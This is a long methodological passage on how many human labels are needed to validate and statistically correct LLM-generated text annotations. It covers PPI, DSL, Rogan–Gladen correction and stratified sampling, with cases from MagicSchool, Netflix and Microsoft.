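In Kim's example, R² is 0.70 and a study would need 200 human labels without the LLM. If the LLM labels 2,000 texts, 65 human labels are enough. If it labels only 400, the study needs about 93.

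However many texts the LLM labels, n can't fall below n\* × (1 − R²), which is 60 in this example. Extra LLM labels reduce the uncertainty about the LLM's share, but reducing the uncertainty about its mistakes takes more human labels. If a study would need 100 human labels without the LLM and R² is 0.1, doubling the LLM's texts from 200 to 400 reduces the number of human labels needed by only two or three. If R² is 0.8, it reduces the number from 33 to 25.

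An R² of 0.70 is hard to reach with yes/no labels. The street-light model is 87.5% accurate but has an R² of 0.46, so the study would need 113 human labels instead of 65. If a category had 5% positives and the model had 90% sensitivity and specificity, R² would be about 0.25 and the study would still need 153 of its 200 labels.

The R² has to come from a pilot study, and a small pilot may overestimate it. If a team plans for an R² of 0.70 and labels 65 texts, but the real value is 0.50, its estimate will be only as precise as one based on about 126 human labels. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low R² or trying a range of values.

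If the LLM is more reliable on some kinds of text than on others, the researcher can also label more of the difficult ones. Kim gives a hypothetical example of two groups of 500 texts, one with an R² of 0.8 and the other with 0.3. The best design uses 33 labels from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Selecting the same share of both groups would require about 102, so the reduction is modest. The largest reduction in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%, when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other.

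### Choosing texts by the model's confidence

The same principle can apply to single texts. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, call their method confidence-driven inference:

1. The LLM labels every text and states how likely each label is to be right.
2. People label a first batch of texts, and a small model learns to predict the LLM's errors from its stated confidence.
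3. Each remaining text gets a chance of selection proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error, scaled to fit the labelling budget.
4. People label the selected texts, and the researchers update the error predictions from time to time.
5. The final estimate divides each human–model difference by the text's chance of selection and chooses λ as in PPI++.

Step 5 prevents oversampling doubtful letters from biasing the result. A doubtful letter with a 20% chance of selection counts five times, and a clear one with a 2% chance counts 50 times.

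The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o on five quantities from social science, using 500 human labels and 100 repetitions. The gain in the table is the increase in effective sample size compared with human labels alone, so a gain of 30% makes 500 labels as informative as 650. The last column shows how often 90% intervals based only on GPT-4o's labels contained the value calculated from all the human labels.

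| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, random selection and λ fixed at 1 | Coverage with GPT-4o's labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of words such as "we" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and headlines that call global warming serious | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news texts | 30% | 21% | 2% |
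| Share of right-leaning news texts | 64% | 61% | 90% |

The third row gives a good reason to correct estimates even when agreement looks respectable. GPT-4o's kappa with the human labels was higher for the headlines (0.57) than for politeness or political bias, yet the link estimated from its labels alone was in the wrong direction.

Gligorić and colleagues needed between about 250 and 750 human labels to match 1,000, at least 25% fewer. Their comparison doesn't show how much of this reduction came from selecting doubtful texts, because the other method both selected texts at random and lacked the adjustable λ. Adding λ to random selection might have removed the two losses.

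The intervals remain valid if the LLM's stated confidence is misleading, but they can become wider than with random selection. Stated confidence was a fairly weak guide to correctness in several of the studies of ROC curves above, so a researcher with few labels should probably keep the texts' chances of selection fairly similar. Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with hundreds of labels, and 40 would leave very little data for learning when the LLM errs.

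Some researchers label only the texts on which the model is least confident. This makes the correction invalid, because it can't account for confident mistakes that have no chance of being selected. Baumann and colleagues tested DSL with this kind of selection in their replication study, and those results are little evidence of how DSL performs when used as intended. They also tested DSL with random selection.

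### Correcting two groups with one set of error rates

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity depend only on the judge, a team using the Rogan–Gladen correction could measure them once and reuse them for every new model it evaluates. Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered multiple-choice questions. An LLM judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the reference labels.

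Fiedler set aside a third of the questions to measure the judges' error rates and compared the models on the rest. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in biology, in percentage points.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
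| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it far behind Qwen, and the true difference lay well outside the interval. Mistral Large had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. When the correction uses the same error rates for both models, the false positive rate cancels out and the corrected difference is the observed difference divided by J. The observed difference was already in the wrong direction, and because J was 0.38 for Qwen, the correction multiplied it by 2.6.

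The same thing can happen with text labels. In the earlier example of north and south, the model created a false difference of 12 points between two districts with equal shares of reports. If the council measured the error rates only in the north and applied them to both districts, the false difference would grow to almost 15 points. Measuring the error rates separately in each district would remove the false difference on average, but would require human labels from both.

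The PPI++ estimates had the right direction but overstated the difference, and their intervals did not contain the true value. Some of this may be chance, because with a judge this weak PPI++ relies mostly on the reference labels in the random third of the questions, and both judges used the same third. That third included about 239 biology questions, so even a sample of that size did not guarantee a good interval.

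Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. The problem was clear from these figures in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind in mathematics, when the models were practically equal. A difference in J that is too small to detect can therefore still distort the comparison between models, and a researcher with a few dozen labels could detect only very large differences.

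### Missed effects

Baumann and colleagues found that correction also makes real effects easier to miss than they are with uncorrected model labels. But this comparison makes uncorrected labels look better than they are, because when thousands of them are assumed to be correct, almost any difference will be statistically significant, whether it is real or not.

In the earlier example, 40% of letters in the north and 30% in the south report broken lights. Suppose the model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both districts, and staff label 50 random letters from each.

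| Labels used | Chance of missing the difference |
|---|---|
| 50 human labels per district | 82% |
| The same human labels combined with the model's, using PPI++ | about 69% |
| 5,000 uncorrected model labels per district | close to 0% |

The corrected test misses far more than the uncorrected test, but less than a test using the human labels alone. The uncorrected test does well only because the model happens to have the same error rates in both districts.

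The rise in missed effects is therefore mostly a result of using intervals that reflect the actual uncertainty. It still matters in practice, because a council that acts only on significant results will often do nothing about a 10-point difference. Correcting the model's labels does little to change that when there are only 100 human labels.

### The threshold of 600 to 1,000 labels

Announcing the results of *Data annotation with large language models* (Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu, 2025), Eddie Yang (2025) wrote that methods such as DSL can reduce bias but often increase standard errors, so they require "600-1000+" human labels "to be beneficial without losing too much precision". The figure comes from re-running published political science analyses with LLM labels.

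That threshold describes a trade-off between bias and precision. It isn't a minimum below which the correction becomes invalid, and the break-even point depends heavily on how biased the model is. For a simple share, PPI has a smaller expected squared error than the uncorrected estimate once the number of human labels exceeds roughly the variance of the human–model differences divided by the squared bias. If people and the model disagree on 12.5% of letters, the results are:

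| Bias in the model's share | Human labels needed before PPI has the smaller error |
|---|---|
| 1 point | about 1,250 |
| 2.5 points | about 200 |
| 5 points | about 50 |

A researcher rarely knows the bias beforehand, and with 40 labels can estimate it only to within about 11 points. Someone who leaves the estimate uncorrected because the sample is small is assuming that the bias is small.

Other studies have tested whether correction gives better estimates than the human labels alone. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared PPI and DSL on four datasets with labels from four language models, repeating each setting 250 times. They estimated logistic regressions with four explanatory variables and used at least 200 expert labels, because the methods became unstable below that number.

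On average, both methods gave regression estimates closer to those from a fully expert-labelled dataset than the expert labels alone did. DSL did better overall, but on one dataset, about misinformation, it did worse than the expert labels alone at every sample size. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues could not explain why. Agreement between the experts and the LLM did not predict the failure, so a researcher could not have anticipated it from an ordinary validation check.

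*Debiasing LLM Annotations in Low-Sample Regimes*, a thesis from the University of Gothenburg, tested DSL and PPI++ on four yes/no tasks with 20 to 200 human labels. Both methods reduced estimation errors even with 20 labels. The improvements were largest and most stable for simple proportions and linear models, while logistic regression estimates remained biased because of an adjustment needed in small samples.

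A few dozen random labels can improve an estimate of one share, but they are too few for a regression with several coefficients. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example in which 13% of job postings belong to the category of interest and the model misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings contains only about 18 misses, spread over ten groups, and the precision of the corrected regression depends on those 18.

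The intervals are also less trustworthy when there are few labels, because they are proven to work only for large samples. If people and the model agreed on all 40 letters, the PPI correction and its standard error would both be zero, and the interval for the share would extend less than 1 point either way. But if they disagreed on 5% of all letters, about 13% of samples of 40 would show no disagreement. A researcher who sees few or no disagreements should use a Wilson interval on the human labels, even though it is wider.

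### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections move the estimate towards the one researchers would get if humans labelled every text. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) examines what happens when the human labels are unreliable, using the example of whether television advertisements tell a story. When a researcher uses such a label to explain another variable, noise in the human labels shrinks the estimated effect to the true effect multiplied by the labels' reliability. With a reliability of 0.7, a true effect of 1.0 becomes 0.7 after correction. Adding more human labels of the same quality makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

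*What is a protest anyway?* (2025) found that correction cannot remove errors that come from a poorly defined category. If the council's codebook doesn't mention letters about dark streets and staff leave them out, the corrected share will exclude them too.

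## When manual checking becomes impractical

The number of texts people have to label depends far more on how rare the category is than on how many texts there are. A council with 100,000 letters and one with ten million need almost the same number of human labels to measure a model's accuracy. But measuring the model's sensitivity takes ten times as many labels when the category covers 1% of the letters as when it covers 10%.

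### Calculating the workload

To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points, a researcher needs about 145 positives. A random sample contains positives only as often as the collection does, so the researcher has to label 145 divided by the prevalence: 1,450 texts at 10% and 14,500 at 1%. The number of human decisions is then:

decisions = (positives needed / prevalence) × annotators per text × categories

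How long manual checking takes depends on the texts. In *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2026) allow ten seconds for a concordance line, which shows a word with the 15 words on either side of it. A letter might take a minute.

| Prevalence | Random texts needed | One annotator, 10 seconds per text | One annotator, 1 minute per text | Three annotators, 1 minute per text |
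|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 580 | 1.6 hours | 10 hours | 29 hours |
| 10% | 1,450 | 4 hours | 24 hours | 73 hours |
| 1% | 14,500 | 40 hours | 242 hours | 725 hours |

The last figure is about 18 weeks of full-time work. The table slightly underestimates the labelling needed, because 1,450 texts at 10% prevalence contain 145 positives only on average. The researcher would have to label about 1,650 texts to be 95% sure of finding that many.

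The same texts can be used to validate several categories, so the rarest category determines how many texts people read. But the annotators still have to judge each text separately for each category. If three people each label 14,500 letters for five categories, they make 217,500 decisions in total.

People have to label again whenever the collection or the codebook changes. If only the prompt or the model changes, the researcher can run the new version on the texts that people have already labelled, although choosing the best of many versions this way makes the chosen version's score too high.

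A new check can also become necessary without warning. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes a case at MagicSchool, an American company that makes AI tools for schools. After a vendor upgraded the model behind one of the company's LLM judges, the share of responses that passed the judge's factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff then had to spend time confirming that the judge had changed and the responses had not.

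### Why overall accuracy stays affordable

Every labelled text counts towards accuracy, so the calculation doesn't depend on how common each category is. Morin and Marttinen Larsson used GPT-5 to classify uses of the verb "consider" in two centuries of American English. The model first labelled each of 99,406 lines by whether it used the verb to evaluate something, as in "they consider him intelligent", and then sorted the 44,527 that did by grammatical form. They estimate that a person would have needed at least 400 hours to make these 143,933 classifications. GPT-5 took under 60 hours and cost about $104.

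To choose the size of the check, they used the standard formula for a proportion, with a correction for the size of the collection, N:

n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

n = n₀ / [1 + (n₀ − 1) / N]

With an expected accuracy p of 96% and a margin of error of 1 percentage point, n₀ is 1,475. The correction lowers this to 1,454 lines for the first task and 1,428 for the second. Checking both samples takes about eight hours at ten seconds a line. GPT-5 was right on 1,440 of the 1,454 lines (99.0%) and 1,416 of the 1,428 (99.2%).

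A precise accuracy can still leave sensitivity almost unknown. Suppose all 14 errors in the first sample had been positives that the model missed:

| Share of positives | Positives among 1,454 texts | Sensitivity if all 14 errors were misses |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 654 | 98% |
| 11.5% | 167 | 92% |
| 1% | about 15 | 7% |

GPT-5 labelled about 45% of the lines as evaluative, so sensitivity in that sample is very unlikely to have been low. In an earlier sample of 200 lines from a web corpus, only 11.5% were evaluative. If a category made up only 1% of lines, the same eight hours of checking would provide almost no information about sensitivity.

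Accuracy within subgroups is uncertain too. The researchers spread each sample over about 85 combinations of decade and genre, an average of 17 lines per combination. The lowest accuracy for any combination in the first task was 91.3%, which could be two errors in 23 lines. The interval would then run from 73% to 98%.

### What flagged texts cannot show

When positives are rare, most of the positives that people find will be among the texts the model flagged. Reading only those texts is enough to estimate precision, but it can't be used to estimate sensitivity, because the positives that the model missed are all among the unflagged texts.

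Suppose a model flags 200 of 10,000 letters. Staff read 50 of the flagged letters and confirm 40, so precision is 80% and the model has found about 160 positives. If they stopped there, sensitivity could be anything from nearly 100% to 2%. They then read 50 of the 9,800 unflagged letters and find one positive. One in 50 of 9,800 is 196 missed positives, so the estimated sensitivity is:

160 / (160 + 196) = 45%

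This estimate of sensitivity depends heavily on a single letter. If staff had found no positives among the 50, it would have been 100%, and if they had found two, it would have been 29%. The Wilson interval for one positive in 50 runs from 0.35% to 10.5%, or about 35 to 1,030 missed letters. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 82%, even if the count of 160 correctly flagged letters were exact.

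Reading more unflagged letters reduces the uncertainty about sensitivity only slowly. If staff read 500 of them and none were positive, the unflagged set could still contain up to 75 positives, and the lower limit for sensitivity would be 68%.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes four detectors built at Microsoft for chatbot behaviour that might harm users psychologically, such as claiming to be conscious. On a small public set of conversations, people checked every response that any detector had flagged. Precision ranged from 66% to 97%, but the researchers say they cannot estimate sensitivity or prevalence from such a check.

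Checking the flags of several models shows how their sensitivities compare, even if the sensitivity of each model is unknown. The number of positives in the collection is unknown but the same for every model, so a model with 160 confirmed positives has twice the sensitivity of a model with 80.

### Stratified sampling

The council's sample of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged letters was stratified. In stratified sampling, researchers divide the collection into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. They do this to label more texts where positives are likely. A simple random sample of 100 letters would have contained three or four positives, whereas the stratified one contained 41.

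The labels then need weights, because each flagged letter in the sample represents 4 letters in the collection and each unflagged one represents 196. Without weights, the model would appear to have found 40 of 41 positives, a sensitivity of 98%, when the weighted estimate is 45%. It is a mistake to report unweighted sensitivity from any sample balanced using the model's own labels.

Stratified sampling assumes that the researcher knows the size of each stratum, draws at random within it, and leaves no stratum out. It doesn't require a good model, though a poor one makes the strata less useful.

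If the model gives scores, the researcher can also sample unflagged texts just below the cut-off separately from the rest. Suppose 800 of the unflagged letters score just below the cut-off and 9,000 have low scores. Staff label 100 from each group and find ten positives in the first group and none in the second. This gives an estimate of 80 missed positives and a sensitivity of 67%. But up to 3.7% of the 9,000 could still be positive, which would add 333 missed positives and lower sensitivity to 28%. The large low-scoring group usually remains the main source of uncertainty, and the only way to reduce that uncertainty is to label many more of its texts.

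Akpinar and colleagues used this approach to estimate precision on real conversations with a companion chatbot. An annotator labelled a blinded, stratified sample of 100 flags, and the researchers weighted the results. Their best system, which passes a simple classifier's flags to an LLM judge, had an estimated precision of 76%, compared with 38% for the classifier alone. Both estimates had wide intervals.

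For their main evaluation, they collected 2,959 human labels on artificial conversations. Only about 2.7% of the LLM's labels on these conversations were positive, so a random sample of that size would have contained about 80 positives, or about ten for each of the eight behaviours. They therefore balanced and stratified the sample, and they warn that the 92.4% agreement between the human and LLM labels applies to the sample, not the whole corpus.

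### Labelling where two models disagree

Another way to find errors is to run two models and have people read the texts that the models label differently, since at least one model must be wrong on each.

Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, needed an LLM judge to mark answers to financial questions. They had DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 judge the same 3,000 answers, and the two disagreed on 252. Without seeing either verdict, one of the researchers labelled all 252, plus 252 randomly chosen answers on which the judges agreed.

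Each labelled disagreement counts as one answer, and each labelled agreement counts as about 11 (2,748 / 252). With these weights, DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of all answers and Claude on 90.0%. Without them, DeepSeek's figure would have been roughly 77%, because the two judges disagreed on half of the labelled cases.

The human labels on answers where Claude and DeepSeek agreed were essential. Based on the published percentages, DeepSeek differed from the human on about 260 of the 3,000 answers, and Claude gave the same verdict as DeepSeek on about 150 of those. Someone who read only the answers where the models disagreed, and assumed that shared verdicts were right, would have missed more than half of DeepSeek's errors.

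To find out which of two models is the better judge, a researcher needs to label only the answers on which the models disagree. Shared verdicts raise or lower both scores equally, so the difference of 1.4 points here comes entirely from the 252 answers on which the judges differed. The human agreed with DeepSeek on about three in five of them. Estimating how good either model is also requires labelling a sample of the answers on which they agree.

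### Stopping as soon as the estimate is precise enough

People who label texts one at a time would like to stop once they know enough, but an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if they fix the sample size in advance. Each time they recalculate the interval, there is another chance that it will miss the true value. With ten evenly spaced recalculations, at least one of the ten intervals will miss it about 19% of the time.

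Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, propose a method that remains valid however often the researcher looks. It works on a stream of texts:

1. One or more LLMs judge each text as it arrives.
2. A program sets the chance that a person will also label it. The chance is higher for texts whose human label is hard to predict, judging by the labels collected so far, and it never falls below a fixed minimum.
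3. A random draw decides. If a person labels the text, the program weights that label and combines it with the LLM judgements much as the correction estimators do.
4. For every possible value of the share of positives, the program keeps a running total that behaves like a gambler's winnings from betting against that value. If the value is correct, there is at most a 5% chance that the winnings will ever reach 20 times the stake. Values that reach this limit drop out, and those that remain form the interval.

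The 5% applies to the whole stream, so the researcher can stop at any time. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 points wide. The best competing method needed about 1,100.

The 21% saving is relative to other methods of the same kind, not to ordinary sampling. A researcher who fixes the size of a simple random sample in advance needs at most about 385 labels, and no model, to get a 95% interval of the same width. Much of the labelling is therefore needed to allow stopping early. This is worthwhile when nobody can say beforehand how many labels will be enough, but a team with a fixed budget should probably fix the sample size.

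The guarantee holds however accurate the LLMs are, but it requires that the texts are independent of one another, that they come from a source that doesn't change over time, and that the program records each text's chance of selection. The method estimates an average, such as the share of positives or the rate of agreement, rather than sensitivity, which is a ratio of two averages. Sensitivity is the share of texts that both the model and people label positive, divided by the share that people label positive. At 1% prevalence, both shares are at most 1%, so an interval 10 points wide for either would be useless.

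### MagicSchool's 21 evaluators

MagicSchool serves millions of messages a month to teachers and students. It runs 21 LLM judges, called evaluators, to check for one kind of product failure each, such as mishandling a crisis or cutting a response short. Analysts have limited time to read the resulting flags. Over six months, the evaluators flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second LLM judge failed to confirm 94% of these flags.

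The company made three changes. An evaluator now runs up to five times on the same response and flags it only if every run does. Each evaluator uses whichever model suits its task. The instructions are also more lenient. Under some of them, for example, the judge should pass a response when the violation is a matter of opinion.

Rohlfs and colleagues measured the effect on 2,482 artificial test cases:

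| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

This is a large improvement for the analysts, although the comparison is not exact. People read all 88 of the later flags, but staff judged many of the earlier ones by fixed rules that dismissed whole groups of similar flags. Those rules may have dismissed some real failures, which might partly explain why the later system appears to find more of them while flagging far less. The team also used the same test cases to choose the settings, so precision on new cases could be lower.

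Individual evaluators varied widely around the average. Two that look for broken or cut-off responses found 30 of the 43 confirmed failures and raised no false alarms. The other 19 were right on 13 of their 58 combined flags, or 22%.

Real failures are too rare in MagicSchool's traffic to measure sensitivity directly, so the team wrote or generated 570 responses with obvious, severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each evaluator, and people reviewed them all. The final evaluators caught every one. A perfect score on 12 cases is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 73.5%, and on 79 cases, as low as 95.4%.

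Even those limits apply only to failures as blatant as the artificial ones. Rohlfs and colleagues say the result is "not a population recall estimate". The changes probably lowered sensitivity for less obvious failures, since requiring five high-certainty verdicts in a row means more borderline cases will be missed. If a single run caught a moderate failure 90% of the time and the runs were independent, all five would catch it only 59% of the time. Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real loss is probably smaller. The team accepts this risk because the evaluators run after the event and a separate system handles live moderation.

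### Netflix's weekly check

In a series of experiments on its mobile app, Netflix had an LLM write short explanations of why a member might like a title. The system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, too many for people to read. LLM judges checked each one against three criteria. The generator revised any that failed, up to three times, and the system dropped those that still failed. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how people kept checking the judges.

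Each week, Netflix had at least three people label about 300 explanations. The sample was stratified by whether the judges had accepted an explanation at once, accepted it after revision, or dropped it, so it covered both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. It also over-represented new titles, where the judges were most likely to make mistakes. Netflix kept the proportions the same each week, so the weeks are comparable, but without weights the error rates apply only to the sample, not to the whole output.

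The team used the majority label as the reference and scored both the judge and each person against it. An alert went off if the judge's score fell more than two standard deviations below the people's average score. The standard deviation measures how much the people's scores differ, so the limit adapts to weeks with difficult texts.

With only three people, one careless rater can lower this limit a lot. If the three score 85%, 90% and 95%, the judge has to reach 80%. If the lowest score is 70% instead, the judge has to reach only about 59%. A small bias works against the judge, because each person's own vote helps form the majority they are scored against. If everyone, including the judge, is right 90% of the time and all errors are independent, the people score about 91% and the judge about 88%.

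No alert went off during the five-week test. That is mildly reassuring, but 300 explanations may include few bad ones. If 30 were bad, a judge whose detection rate had dropped from 90% to 80% would catch 24 instead of 27, a difference too small to tell from chance in a single week. Netflix also hasn't yet had to use its procedure for retuning a judge after an alert.

The weekly reading was perhaps most useful for finding problems that the agreement scores didn't measure. Reviewers noticed comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts, and explanations that met every criterion but were still confusing. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of Netflix's October 2026 blog post, also mentions explanations that satisfied a criterion with one empty adjective, such as "exciting". When a problem recurred, Netflix's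 experts rewrote the guidelines for both the raters and the judges.

### Validation without human labels

In *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, Federal Reserve economist Hansen (2026) argues that researchers can do without human labels altogether. Hansen points out that annotators get tired, disagree and interpret instructions differently, and that many crowd workers now use LLMs themselves. If the human labels are unreliable, disagreement with them proves little about the model.

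Hansen's alternative is to test whether a label contains enough information to reconstruct the kind of text it came from:

1. The LLM labels a passage, for example as negative.
2. The LLM writes 100 new negative passages on the same broad subject and in a similar style.
3. A second model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program calculates how similar the new passages are to the original on average.
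4. The program repeats the calculation with generated passages in place of the original, which shows what similarity to expect when the label is right. It rejects the label if the original's average is in the lowest 5%.

Two other conditions have to hold first. The LLM has to recover the intended label at least 90% of the time when it labels passages it generated itself, and passages written for different labels have to differ measurably from each other.

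In one of Hansen's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled a passage from a bank's annual report as negative. Claude recovered that label for all 100 generated passages, and the similarity was 0.623, just above the minimum of 0.620, so the label passed the test. When Claude wrongly labelled the same passage as being about investments, the similarity was 0.545, below the minimum of 0.590, and the test correctly rejected the label.

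A researcher could learn from the first condition alone, without any human labels, that a category is too vague to use. On a five-point sentiment scale, for example, Claude recovered the label "mostly negative" for only 5% to 7% of the passages it had written to fit it.

The test cannot detect an error that the LLM makes both when labelling texts and when writing them. If it swapped positive and negative in both steps, every check would pass. Hansen considers such perfectly matched errors very unlikely, and for positive and negative sentiment that seems right. The claim is much less convincing for categories that depend on a codebook. If a model does not count letters about dark streets as reports of broken lights, it will label them "no" and may also write such letters when asked for examples of "no", so the wrong label can pass.

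Hansen also compared the test with human labels on 200 sentences of financial news. In the half on which all the human annotators had agreed, 82% of Claude's labels passed the test and 92% matched the human label. In the half on which the annotators were divided, the figures were 68% and 65%. (These percentages leave out 34 sentences that failed the preliminary conditions.)

The overall rates are fairly close, but they don't show whether the test picks out the right labels. Hansen's detailed counts for the two halves together do:

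| | Labels | Passed Hansen's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude agreed with the human label | 130 | 104 (80%) |
| Claude disagreed with the human label | 36 | 21 (58%) |

So the test is somewhat informative, but it accepted most of the labels that people had rejected, including five of the seven on which the human annotators had been unanimous. Hansen replies that Claude may have been right. One of those seven sentences gives a company's expected restructuring costs. Every annotator called it neutral and Claude called it negative, and an investor might well agree with Claude. But the test can't determine which reading the study needs, so someone still has to decide. It is also unsuitable for categories such as hate speech, since an LLM may recognise hate speech but refuse to write it.

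### Agreement with another model

One shortcut is to have a second LLM confirm the labels. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this on a task for which many human judgements exist. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, and the published label records which one is supposed to be acceptable. In 19 of 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, at most half the judges chose the intended sentence. The same was true of 112 of 1,693 pairs in Quebec French.

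Three recent LLMs judged which sentence in each pair was better. The researchers scored the LLMs, and small groups of the human judges, against the remaining human judges.

| | Agreement with the majority, English | Unsupported labels found, English | Unsupported labels found, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 50% |
| Majority of five people | 93% | 44% | 49% |
| Each of three LLMs | 94% to 95% | 9% to 20% | 38% to 46% |
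| Majority of the three LLMs | 95% | 11% | 39% |

Bad labels are rare, so agreement is a misleading measure of how well LLMs find them, just as accuracy is for other rare categories. The LLMs had higher agreement than five people, but a program that accepted every published English label would also score about 95% and find no bad labels.

The English figures are weaker evidence on detection than they appear, because they are based on only 19 pairs. A single human judge also raised many false alarms, since only 16% of the pairs that one judge rejected had unsupported labels. The best LLM in English had a lower F1 than three human judges, but the interval for the difference included zero. In French, where there were more unsupported labels, all three LLMs did about as well as a single human judge.

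The stronger result is that the pairs the LLMs wrongly rejected tended to be harder. Tang and Qu tested ten small open language models on pairs whose labels people supported. The models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on pairs that Gemini 3.8 Flash had flagged as doubtful than on those it had accepted. The models were also less accurate on pairs that people had objected to, but the gap for a single judge was smaller, at 13.7 points.

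Removing everything Gemini flagged raised the ten models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs left it unchanged. In French, Gemini's filter discarded 426 pairs, of which only 85 had labels that people did not support. A repeat on 756 Dutch pairs, with the whole procedure fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points. The filtering distorted the ten models' absolute scores but hardly changed their ranking.

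The same thing could happen with the council's letters, although grammar is a narrow test and the ten models were much smaller than those now used for annotation. If staff used a second model to remove doubtful reference labels, it might make the same mistake as the first model on the "pitch black again" letter and discard the correct label. The first model's measured sensitivity would then rise, although it would still miss the same reports.
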